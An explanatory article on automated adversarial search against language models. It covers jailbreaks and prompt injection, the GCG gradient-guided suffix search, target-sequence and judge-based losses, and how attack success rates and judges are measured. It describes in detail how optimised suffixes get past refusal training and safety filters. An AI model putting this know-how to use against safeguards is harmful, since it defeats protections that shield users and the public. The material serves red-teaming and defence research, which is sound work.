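# Automated Search for Adversarial Prompts and the Case for Testing Many Methods

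## What automated adversarial search is

Automated adversarial search uses an algorithm to look for text that makes a language model, or a safety filter around it, fail. The algorithm tries a piece of text on the system, measures how close the outcome came to the intended failure, and uses that measurement to decide what to try next. People did this work by hand first, and many still do. Early attacks on chatbots were mostly prompts written by users, such as role-play scenes with a character who has no rules. Attempts to automate the work had little success until 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues used an algorithm to find short strings of text that got past the safety training of several commercial chatbots (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

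### Tokens, refusals and filters

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Zou and colleagues describe the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

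A chatbot's user types only part of the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first, followed by the user's message and then a marker after which the reply begins.

A refusal is a sequence of tokens with a certain probability. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings of replies, partly to curb harmful output, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The part of this further training called refusal training makes "I can't help with that" the likely reply to requests the developer wants refused. Other replies keep some probability, usually a very small one, which depends on every token in the input. An attacker who can add tokens to the input can therefore try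 to raise it.

Many developers supplement refusal training with safety filters, which are separate classifiers that block harmful inputs or outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input filter, which labels a user's request safe or unsafe before the model receives it. An output filter checks the model's reply. In one design, which *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) summarises, the filter scores each token as the model produces it and stops the reply once the estimated harm crosses a threshold.

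The AI developer Anthropic reported that its first "Constitutional Classifiers", filters that screened inputs and outputs separately, cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the system to refuse slightly more harmless queries. The company later replaced the separate filters with one that reads each reply together with the request, because some replies look innocent on their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as layers of one defence.

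For a tester, this means that the target model is the whole assembly. A string that defeats a bare model's refusal training may fail in deployment because the input filter blocks it. In other cases, the model refuses a request that the filter let through.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a user output the developer meant the model to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the result of a software tool, and those instructions divert the model from the user's task. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling AI systems to reply with a limerick about cheese. If the assistant produces the limerick, the injection has worked. The same weakness is more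 serious in an assistant that can send email or delete files.

NIST traces the problem to data and instructions reaching the model in the single run of tokens described above, rather than through separate channels. Its terms differ a little from common usage. It calls the web-page case "indirect prompt injection" and reserves "direct prompt injection" for users who try to override the developer's instructions themselves, which overlaps with jailbreaking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" on its own for attacks by a third party against the user's intent. This sense is the most useful for testing because it makes clear who controls which part of the input. A search for jailbreaks may change the user's message, while a search for injections may change only the web page or the email.

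### Why the search is hard

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that a search selects and adds to the end of a request. The open Llama 2 models use a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 32,000^20 possible values, or about 10^90, which is too many for any computer to try.

A more modest plan is to start from some suffix and improve it one token at a time. With 20 positions and 32,000 possible tokens for each, a single step offers 640,000 replacements. Zou and colleagues consider it infeasible to evaluate them all, so their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a shortcut to pick a few hundred per step. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each in a GCG run, or 256,000 queries in total. That is a lot of computation for one short suffix, but less than half of what it would take to test every single-token replacement once.

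Text is also hard to optimise in this way because it is made of discrete tokens. In an attack on an image classifier, the attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter and see whether that helps. In a prompt, the smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace a whole token, and even a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour by a large and unpredictable amount.

The figure of 10^90 counts all suffixes, and an unknown share of them may work, so it doesn't show that successful ones are rare. The attacker needs only one, but the space is too large to enumerate blindly, so a practical search needs some signal for telling better candidates from worse ones.

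### The loop that the methods share

Nasr and colleagues point out that most successful attacks on language models follow the same four-step loop. The search proposes candidates, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates its starting point or how it proposes new candidates.

A toy case makes the steps concrete. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of six words: *red, blue, sky, stone, lamp, run*. Asked to name a colour, it nearly always answers "red", and the tester would like it to answer "blue". The tester may add two words to the request, and starts with "stone run", which gives "blue" a probability of 0.02. (All the numbers here are invented.)

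- **Propose.** The search generates three variants, each with one word changed: "lamp run", "stone lamp" and "stone sky".
- **Score.** The probabilities of "blue" are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.20. Many methods convert such a probability into a loss, a number that the search tries to lower, by taking its negative logarithm. The losses are about 3.5, 4.6 and 1.6, against 3.9 for the starting string.
- **Select.** "Stone sky" has the lowest loss, so the search keeps it.
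- **Update.** "Stone sky" becomes the new starting point. In the next round "sky sky" might bring the probability to 0.55.

With six words and two positions, there are only 36 possible endings, so the tester could have tried them all. The loop is still practical with 32,000 words and 20 positions, but trying every ending is not.

Human testers go through the same cycle when they write a prompt, read the reply and revise the prompt. Automated search differs in speed and in where the ideas come from.

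### What the tester can see

The toy search relied on knowing that one string had a probability of 0.03 and another 0.20. Testers often lack this information, and how much they have determines which searches they can run.

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient is a set of slopes that estimates how each possible replacement would change the loss. The estimates are rough, but they let the tester shortlist replacements without trying each one. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can have it for models with published weights.

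Some services return scores with their output, typically the probabilities of the tokens the model considered. The tester can then rank candidates as in the toy example but must find them without gradients. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls this gray-box access, while Nasr and colleagues count it as black-box access, the general term for testing without access to the model's internals.

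Often the tester sees only the text of the reply. In the toy case, the tester would see "red" most of the time for all four strings. To notice that "stone sky" is better than "stone run", the tester would have to run each perhaps twenty times or find another score, such as a second model's rating of how close a reply came to the goal.

Automated search can work even with the least informative feedback, which is only whether the system blocked or allowed an input. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that a fully automated method had found jailbreaks against some of the strongest deployed filters under this condition.

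The methods fall into three families, which differ mainly in how they propose candidates. Gradient-guided search uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, so it needs white-box access. Gradient-free search makes random or rule-based changes and keeps those that help. Output scores are useful for this, but plain text can be enough. In the third family, a language model acts as the attacker. It writes a prompt, receives the target model's reply and a rating, and then writes a better prompt. The families can overlap. For example, the search method of Nasr and colleagues keeps a pool of promising candidates, as an evolutionary algorithm does, but uses a language model to write the variations.

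A search that swaps individual tokens tends to end in a meaningless jumble of word fragments and punctuation, because its loss does not reward text that makes sense. Attacker models instead produce ordinary readable prose. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak methods, finds that most attacks now work on whole prompts and need only black-box access, and that they take fewer queries and less computing per candidate than work on single tokens. A tester can push a token-level search towards readable text by penalizing improbable wording, but this makes the search harder.

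### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it succeeds within a stated budget. Suppose a tester has 50 requests that the target model should refuse and allows 20 target calls per request, where a target call is one response from the target model. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a success. If the attack gets at least one success on 12 of the 50 requests, the attack success rate is 12/50, or 24%.

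The success rate should be reported with the budget because it depends on how many calls the tester allows per request. If the tester had stopped after one call per request, the attack would perhaps have succeeded on only 4 requests, and the rate would have been 8% for the same model and attack.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define the rate as the proportion of jailbroken responses among all inputs tried. If the tester in the example used all 1,000 calls and the judge marked 30 responses as successes, that definition gives 3%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be off by a factor of eight. Srivastava and colleagues add that the score varies between sessions, because models choose their tokens partly at random, and that it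 means little if the requests do not fit the application. A bank's chatbot, for example, should be tested with requests about banking.

A low rate can also be misleading, because a system that refuses everything scores zero. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. This matters in cybersecurity because most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

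### Why defenders run these tests

Developers use automated search to find weaknesses before release, to compare versions of a safeguard, and to collect failures to train better filters. Outsiders use it to check developers' claims. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated the cost, for each model, of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

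A search is more informative when it finds a successful attack than when it finds none. One verified success proves that the weakness exists, and the developer can reproduce it and work on it. The result may still overstate the danger if the judge was too generous or if the search used gradients that a real attacker would not have.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because the system may be robust or the search may have been too weak, too short or of the wrong kind. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They conclude that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. FAR.AI likewise says that the result for its two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety", and that an expert attacker would probably find more than its toolkit did.

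A pass still has some value. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed for some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Such an increase will stop many casual attackers and give the developer more time to notice the persistent ones. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve, and that any result applies to the system as it was when tested. A new attack or further training can change the result.

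## Defining what counts as a successful attack

An automated attack relies on two measurements that are easy to confuse. The first is the guiding score, which the search computes thousands of times to choose between candidate prompts, so it must be quick to compute and sensitive to small differences in quality between candidates. The second is the verdict of success or failure on each request, which the tester uses to calculate the attack success rate. This verdict must be accurate, but it can be slow and coarse.

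In the toy search for "blue", the score that guided the search was almost the same as the measure of success, since a higher probability of "blue" meant a better chance of success. In a real jailbreak test, however, a search can reach a near-perfect score without producing any reply that a careful reader would call a success.

### The target-sequence loss

Many attacks share the guiding score that Zou and colleagues used. The tester chooses a target, a short sequence of tokens with which the reply should begin, and the search lowers the negative log probability of that target given the input x:

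L(x) = −log p(target | x)

Since the probability of a sequence is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the loss has one term for each target token:

L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Suppose the target is the three-token phrase "Blue is best", and the model gives "Blue" a made-up probability of 0.02, "is" a probability of 0.5 after "Blue", and "best" a probability of 0.1 after "Blue is". With natural logarithms, the three terms are 3.9, 0.7 and 2.3, so the loss is 6.9, and the whole phrase has a probability of 0.001. If a new suffix raises the probability of "Blue" to 0.20 without changing the other two probabilities, the loss falls to 4.6. Each drop of 2.3 in the loss means the target is ten times as likely.

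The summed loss can fall even when the first token becomes less likely. Another suffix might leave "Blue" at 0.02 but raise the other two tokens to 0.9. Its loss is 4.1, so the search would prefer it, although the model now starts with "Blue" one time in fifty instead of one time in five. Some searches correct for this. One loss function in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives the first token five times the weight of the others because it strongly influences the rest of the reply.

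### Why the target is an affirmative opening

Ideally, a jailbreak search would raise the combined probability of every reply that counts as a success. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) define this as an "oracle" objective in *AdvPrefix* but set it aside because there are far too many such replies to add up their probabilities. A single complete answer is also a poor target because, as Zou and colleagues point out, it fixes one wording out of many, perhaps one the model would hardly ever use, and fits only one request.

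These searches aim for an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about cheese", and leave the rest of the reply open, on the assumption that a model that has started to comply will probably continue. The target repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke would score just as well.

Getting a model to begin with a chosen affirmative opening often fails to produce a harmful answer. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a suffix that gave the chosen opening a probability of more than 60% on one of Google's Gemma models. The model began with that opening but completed the answer harmlessly. The researchers call the affirmative objective "inconsistent", meaning that a better score does not reliably make a stronger attack.

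Zhu and colleagues measured how common this is. They ran GCG, the gradient-guided search of Zou and colleagues, 800 times against four open models and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on every model, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and tended to produce the target opening followed by an incomplete, off-topic or unrealistic answer. Attacks with lower losses had fewer refusals but more of these inadequate answers, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out a weak search as the cause, they also wrote the opening into the model's reply, which brings the loss to zero. Most of the completed replies were still failures.

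The affirmative target can also be needlessly hard to reach. Llama 3 usually begins its answers with "Here" and seldom with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target, the search reached lower losses and succeeded more often. Selecting openings for each model that it produces readily and follows with full answers raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%, with no change to the search algorithm. A tester who had stopped at 16% would have overestimated the model's robustness because the target was badly chosen.

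### Judges and internal activations as guides

A search does not need a fixed target if a judge scores the model's actual replies. Geisler and colleagues maximise the expected reward, which is the average judge score over the replies the model would give to an input. If the judge's score is an accurate probability that a reply is harmful, this average is the probability of getting a harmful reply, which is close to what the tester wants to know.

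REINFORCE, the older reinforcement-learning method in their title, estimates from a few samples how to raise such an average. At each step the search collects up to four replies. These are an affirmative opening as a starting point, the model's most likely reply, a random reply and, if an earlier step produced one, a harmful reply. The search then compares each reply's score with the mean of the others. If a judge scores three limericks 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the first is 0.75 above the mean of the other two, while the second and third are 0.30 and 0.45 below the corresponding means. The search looks for a suffix that makes the first limerick more likely and the other two less likely, in proportion to those differences.

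Geisler and colleagues based their reward on a classifier that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had trained for *HarmBench*, a benchmark on which they compared 18 attacks. The classifier's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which gave the search little indication of whether a prompt was improving, so Geisler and colleagues also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. With this reward instead of the affirmative target, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%. Against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce nonsense when it starts on harmful content, the success rate rose from 2% to 23%.

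Testers with white-box access can also target the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Earlier research had found that refusal in some open models depends largely on one direction in activation space. Researchers can estimate this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Cakar and colleagues used a loss that measures how far the activations point in that direction. Minimizing it is meant to suppress the mechanism behind a refusal, whatever words the model would have used.

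The success rates of these attacks depend almost entirely on how success is judged. When any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack with the best alternative objective reached 91% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 76% for ordinary GCG. Under the HarmBench classifier, the same two attacks scored 1% and 0%. Even with no attack, 39% of the replies contained no refusal phrase, and the classifier found none of them harmful. The suffixes changed how the model refused but very rarely made it comply.

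### What the verdict should count

Before choosing a judge, a tester has to decide what counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues count any reply in which the model performs the harmful behaviour or clearly tries to. If the request is for a malicious program, code with a bug in it still counts. They do this to keep a model's competence separate from its safety measures, so that a model does not look safe merely because it lacks skill.

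In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful only if the model gives useful help. They had tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, but the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal would not interfere. One setting used Dolphin, a model without safety training, and the other used harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers.

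Each definition suits a different question. A developer who wants to know whether refusal training holds should count any attempt by the model to comply, because the next model may be able to complete the task correctly. Someone estimating how much a jailbreak would help a criminal today should count only useful answers. The choice also depends on the type of harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that dangerous instructions must be correct to be useful, whereas a harassing message does harm simply by existing.

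### Phrase lists, classifiers, rubrics and people

The oldest automatic check searches a reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it only shows that the model did not refuse in one of the expected ways. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. Its success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded the replies with StrongREJECT's instructions. One of the target models had often just translated the request back into English. Phrase matching can also miss successful attacks, because models sometimes refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway.

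The result also depends on where the reply is cut off. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the target model generates can change success rates by up to 30% under phrase matching. Earlier papers did not use a standard number, which in their view makes comparisons between those papers effectively meaningless. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

HarmBench's own verdict comes from a version of Llama 2 13B trained to decide whether a reply shows a given behaviour. To check classifiers of this kind, Mazeika and colleagues devised three tests with unusual replies:

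- **The model refuses at first and then complies.** A classifier that relies on the opening words will miss the success.
- **The reply is a random harmless paragraph.** A classifier that treats every non-refusal as a success will count it.
- **The reply is harmful but belongs to a different request.** A classifier that reacts to alarming vocabulary will count it, although the attack did not get what it asked for.

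Many earlier classifiers did badly on these simple cases. HarmBench avoids the problem for copyrighted text by checking mechanically whether the reply contains the protected passage. Prompt injection tests can often use a similar mechanical check, such as whether the assistant sent the email or wrote the limerick.

A rubric breaks the verdict into smaller questions. Under StrongREJECT, a language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

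score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero whatever else it contains. A reply with a 4 for specificity and a 2 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues require more than 0.5 for a success, so this reply would narrowly fail.

Souly and colleagues compared several evaluators' scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the average amount by which an evaluator's scores exceeded the human ratings, and error is the average distance between them in either direction. Rank correlation measures how closely an evaluator reproduced the human ranking of attacks, where 1 is a perfect match.

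| Evaluator | Bias | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a general harm scale | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The negative correlation for phrase matching means it tended to rank attacks in the opposite order from the human raters. Attacks that make a model produce incoherent text rarely trigger a refusal phrase, so phrase matching scores them highly. The comparison somewhat favors StrongREJECT, because the human raters judged usefulness to an attacker, which is what StrongREJECT was built to measure.

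Researchers check all of these methods against human review, but human review is expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on having five people rate each of those 1,361 replies. Reviewers also disagree, especially about partial answers.

### How often judges are wrong

The most direct recent comparison is Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which ran six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same general-purpose language model for every evaluator that needed one. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, gives a single overall verdict and did worse. On the second set it was right 85.5% of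 the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it called successes were actually successes. Because most replies in that set were failures, a judge could be right about most of them and still greatly overstate the success rate. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, since the same researchers created JADES and that set.

Judges also miss real jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's leaderboard, compares a combination of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 examples. The combination matched the human labels on 89.0% of them. False positives were below 3% in every domain except chemical threats, where they reached 7.6%. But the evaluators missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology.

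*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result: four safety judges performed close to chance on replies to adversarial attacks, and no change of threshold fixed this. Much of the conflict with the other measurements comes from the choice of replies. Human labellers saw only replies that a StrongREJECT classifier had already marked as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals that any judge handles well. They found 1,437 of these 6,642 replies (22%) harmful. The near-chance figure therefore describes how well judges classify replies that another judge has marked as harmful, not their accuracy on all replies. It is still troubling, because a reported attack success rate is a count of exactly such replies.

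Older judges may also overstate how often attacks succeed against newer models. Zhu and colleagues found that common judges put the success rate on Gemma 2 at nearly 40% when the true figure was 10%. They suggest that developers built these judges on replies from older models, which mostly either refused or complied, whereas newer models often give answers that only look compliant. In one case, the request used "plant" in a criminal sense and the model replied with advice on choosing and watering seeds, which StrongREJECT's classifier scored 0.93 out of 1.

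### How errors add up over many attempts

A small error rate per reply can become a large one per request. Most studies count a request as broken if any of its replies passes the judge. If the judge wrongly passes a fraction f of failed replies, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in K attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a request is about 10% after ten attempts, 39% after fifty and 63% after a hundred. In a test of 50 requests with 100 attempts each, the tester would report successful attacks on about 32 of the requests, even if the model never complied.

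Real mistakes are rarely independent. If all of a judge's errors came from one of the fifty requests, and it passed half of the failed replies to that request, its average error rate would again be 1%. But after 100 attempts, it would have wrongly counted only that one request, or 2% of the total. The formula therefore illustrates the danger but cannot be used to correct a result. To make that correction, a tester needs to check the judge on whole runs, with the same number of attempts and the same way of picking the best reply.

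Misses, by contrast, matter less as the number of attempts grows. If an attack truly succeeds three times on a request and the judge misses each success with a probability of 23.6%, it will miss all three only about 1% of the time, again assuming independence. Because false alarms accumulate with more attempts, a judge that understates success in a single-attempt test may overstate it in a long one.

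Even for single replies, the direction of the error depends on the strength of the attack. Nguyen and colleagues give the relation

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures passed × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 76% of successful attempts but also counts 2% of failed ones as successes. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 39%, and one with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 2.7%, nearly triple the true figure. If the judge's error rates also differ between attacks, for instance because one attack produces stranger text, the measured rates can rank the attacks in the wrong order.

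*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how a judge's errors can change the ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the reply a judge scores highest, had the best reported success rate in one comparison. It had the worst after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were actually harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful, a single one is weak evidence, but five give a 71% chance that at least one is harmful, provided that the errors are independent.

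### Why the final judge should be a different one

When a search is guided by the judge's scores, a reply that the judge wrongly counts as a success earns the same reward as a real success and may be much easier to obtain. The search will therefore drift towards the judge's errors, even though nobody intends it to. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier studies had reported success on the same metric their attack optimised, and warn that this can lead to substantial gaming. They advise keeping a separate classifier for the final verdict and a separate set of test behaviours that nobody has used for tuning.

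This affects the results of Geisler and colleagues described above, because their judge-guided version of GCG used one HarmBench classifier both to guide the search and to decide whether it had worked. They checked random examples and saw no systematic problem. They also applied their objective to a second search algorithm, using a smaller HarmBench classifier to guide the search and the original one to judge success. The success rate rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 56% to 82% on the smallest Gemma model. The improvement is therefore probably real, though the two classifiers come from the same project and may share some weaknesses.

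When a language model writes the attacks, it can be less obvious that an attack and its grader share a model. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the model that graded the replies had also written the prompts for a persuasion-based attack. That attack ranked first under this grader, with a success rate of 52.7%, but a separate classifier put the rate at 6.7%. The grader may have been biased towards its own prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule this out. The gap doesn't prove it, though, because the two evaluators measure different things.

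Using a different judge for the final scoring is not enough if the guiding judge determines which replies are available to score. When a search stops at the first reply the guiding judge marks as a success, the final judge can score only that reply. If it is a false positive, the search may have missed a real success that a few more attempts would have produced. Continuing the search and saving every reply avoids this problem.

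Adding a second judge, or taking a vote among several, does not guarantee an independent check. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict. One judge was right on 54% of a balanced sample but on only 17% of the replies that all the others had misjudged. People therefore still need to read some of the replies. Reading those flagged as successful attacks shows how many were flagged wrongly, and reading a random sample of the rest helps estimate how many successes the judge missed.

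## Searching with the model's gradients

Gradient-guided search uses the slope of the loss to choose the few token replacements worth testing. Researchers had applied the main idea to small text classifiers by 2017, but it didn't work reliably on chatbots with refusal training until 2023.

### From text classifiers to chatbots

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but text can't be changed by very small amounts. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got around this in an attack on a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position shows which character it is. Replacing a character moves the 1, and the gradient estimates how that move changes the loss. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which computes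 the gradient, are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap in the text. Measuring the effects exactly would take a forward pass for each swap. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

Two later projects turned this into a search for whole strings. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, averaged the gradient over many inputs to find one string that worked on most of them. Three unrelated words at the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for prompts that would bring out what a model had learned, rather than for attacks. Their best prompt for judging film reviews added "atmosphere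 alot dialogue Clone totally" to the review and had the model fill in the next word. It gave the right verdict 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the handwritten "this movie was". Both searches also ran the model on the most promising replacements and compared the real losses, whereas HotFlip had relied on the estimates alone.

The same techniques mostly failed against chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic output, produce a chosen toxic phrase. They used two of the best available attacks, which could use up to 30 tokens. ARCA, a refinement of AutoPrompt, succeeded at most 8% of the time. GBDA, which belongs to a different branch of the family described below, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

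The attacks could have failed because Vicuna was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. For example, the small model GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after the word "Barack", but with the right text in front it writes a closing bracket instead. They found such cases by brute force, then tested whether each attack could find any text with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. The figures for GBDA were 3.1% and 9.5%. The attacks were clearly too weak for their failure on Vicuna to show that it was robust, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack would succeed. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month.

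### One step of GCG

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats five operations. The numbers below are from the original experiments, which used a 20-token suffix.

1. **Compute the gradient.** One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible single-token replacement, 640,000 in all for Llama 2.
2. **Make a shortlist.** At each position, the search keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, or 5,120 possible replacements in all.
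3. **Draw a batch.** It creates 512 candidates at random. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one token replaced by a token from the shortlist for that position.
4. **Evaluate the batch.** It runs the model on all 512 candidates and computes the exact loss for each.
5. **Keep the best.** The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The gradient exists because of how a model reads its input. The first layer looks up each token in a table and retrieves its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. A lookup has no gradient. But as *ADAPT* (2026), which applies this kind of search to the harmless task of finding text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, explains, multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the whole table gives the same embedding, and a multiplication does have a gradient. At each position, the result is a list g with one number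 per token. The estimated effect of replacing the current token c with another token v is

L(after) − L(before) ≈ g(v) − g(c)

g(c) is the same for every replacement at a given position, so the search can rank the tokens there by g(v) and take the lowest.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt in one seemingly minor way. AutoPrompt picks a single position in advance and evaluates a whole batch of replacements there, while GCG spreads the same number of evaluations over all positions.

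The published algorithm compares the candidates only with each other, not with the current suffix. If all 512 are worse than the current suffix, the search still moves to the best of them and the loss goes up.

### Why the gradient only makes a shortlist

The estimate extrapolates in a straight line from the slope of the loss at the current token. It can be inaccurate because the embeddings of the current token and its replacement can be far apart, and the slope may change between them.

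The toy model with six words shows what can go wrong. The tester wants it to answer "blue", and the current ending, "stone run", gives a loss of 3.9. Suppose that each word's embedding is a single number e, and that the loss depends on the second word as follows:

L(e) = 3.9 − 3e + 0.7e²

The current word, "run", has an embedding of 0, where the slope is −3. The estimated change in loss from switching to a word with embedding e is therefore −3e. The actual loss also includes the curved term, 0.7e², which does not affect the gradient at "run".

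| Second word | Embedding e | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 4.5 | −13.5 | −9.6 | 4.6 |
| sky | 1 | −3.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| blue | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| run (current) | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| stone | −1 | +3.0 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| red | −2 | +6.0 | 9.9 | 12.7 |

The gradient ranks "lamp" first, but "lamp" raises the loss from 3.9 to 4.6. Its estimated loss of −9.6 is impossible, because a negative log probability cannot be below zero. "Sky", which the gradient ranks second, lowers the loss to 1.6. The estimates are good for words close to "run" but very poor for "lamp", which is so far in the downhill direction that the loss has passed its minimum and risen again.

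A search that relied on the gradient alone would switch to "lamp" and increase the loss. If GCG shortlisted two words per position, it would have "lamp" and "sky" for the second word and, say, "lamp" and "blue" for the first. It might then test three of these four replacements: "lamp run", "stone lamp" and "stone sky". Their exact losses are 3.5, 4.6 and 1.6, so it keeps "stone sky". With a shortlist of one word per position, it would not have tried "sky" as the second word.

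Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of one, which leaves more room for this kind of error. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss, and gives this as the reason for checking every candidate. The check covers only shortlisted tokens, so the search can still miss a good token that the gradient ranked too low. According to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), errors in the linear estimate make the search fail when the objective is complex or the model heavily defended.

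### What a run costs

A standard GCG run evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a single 20-token suffix that may work for only one request.

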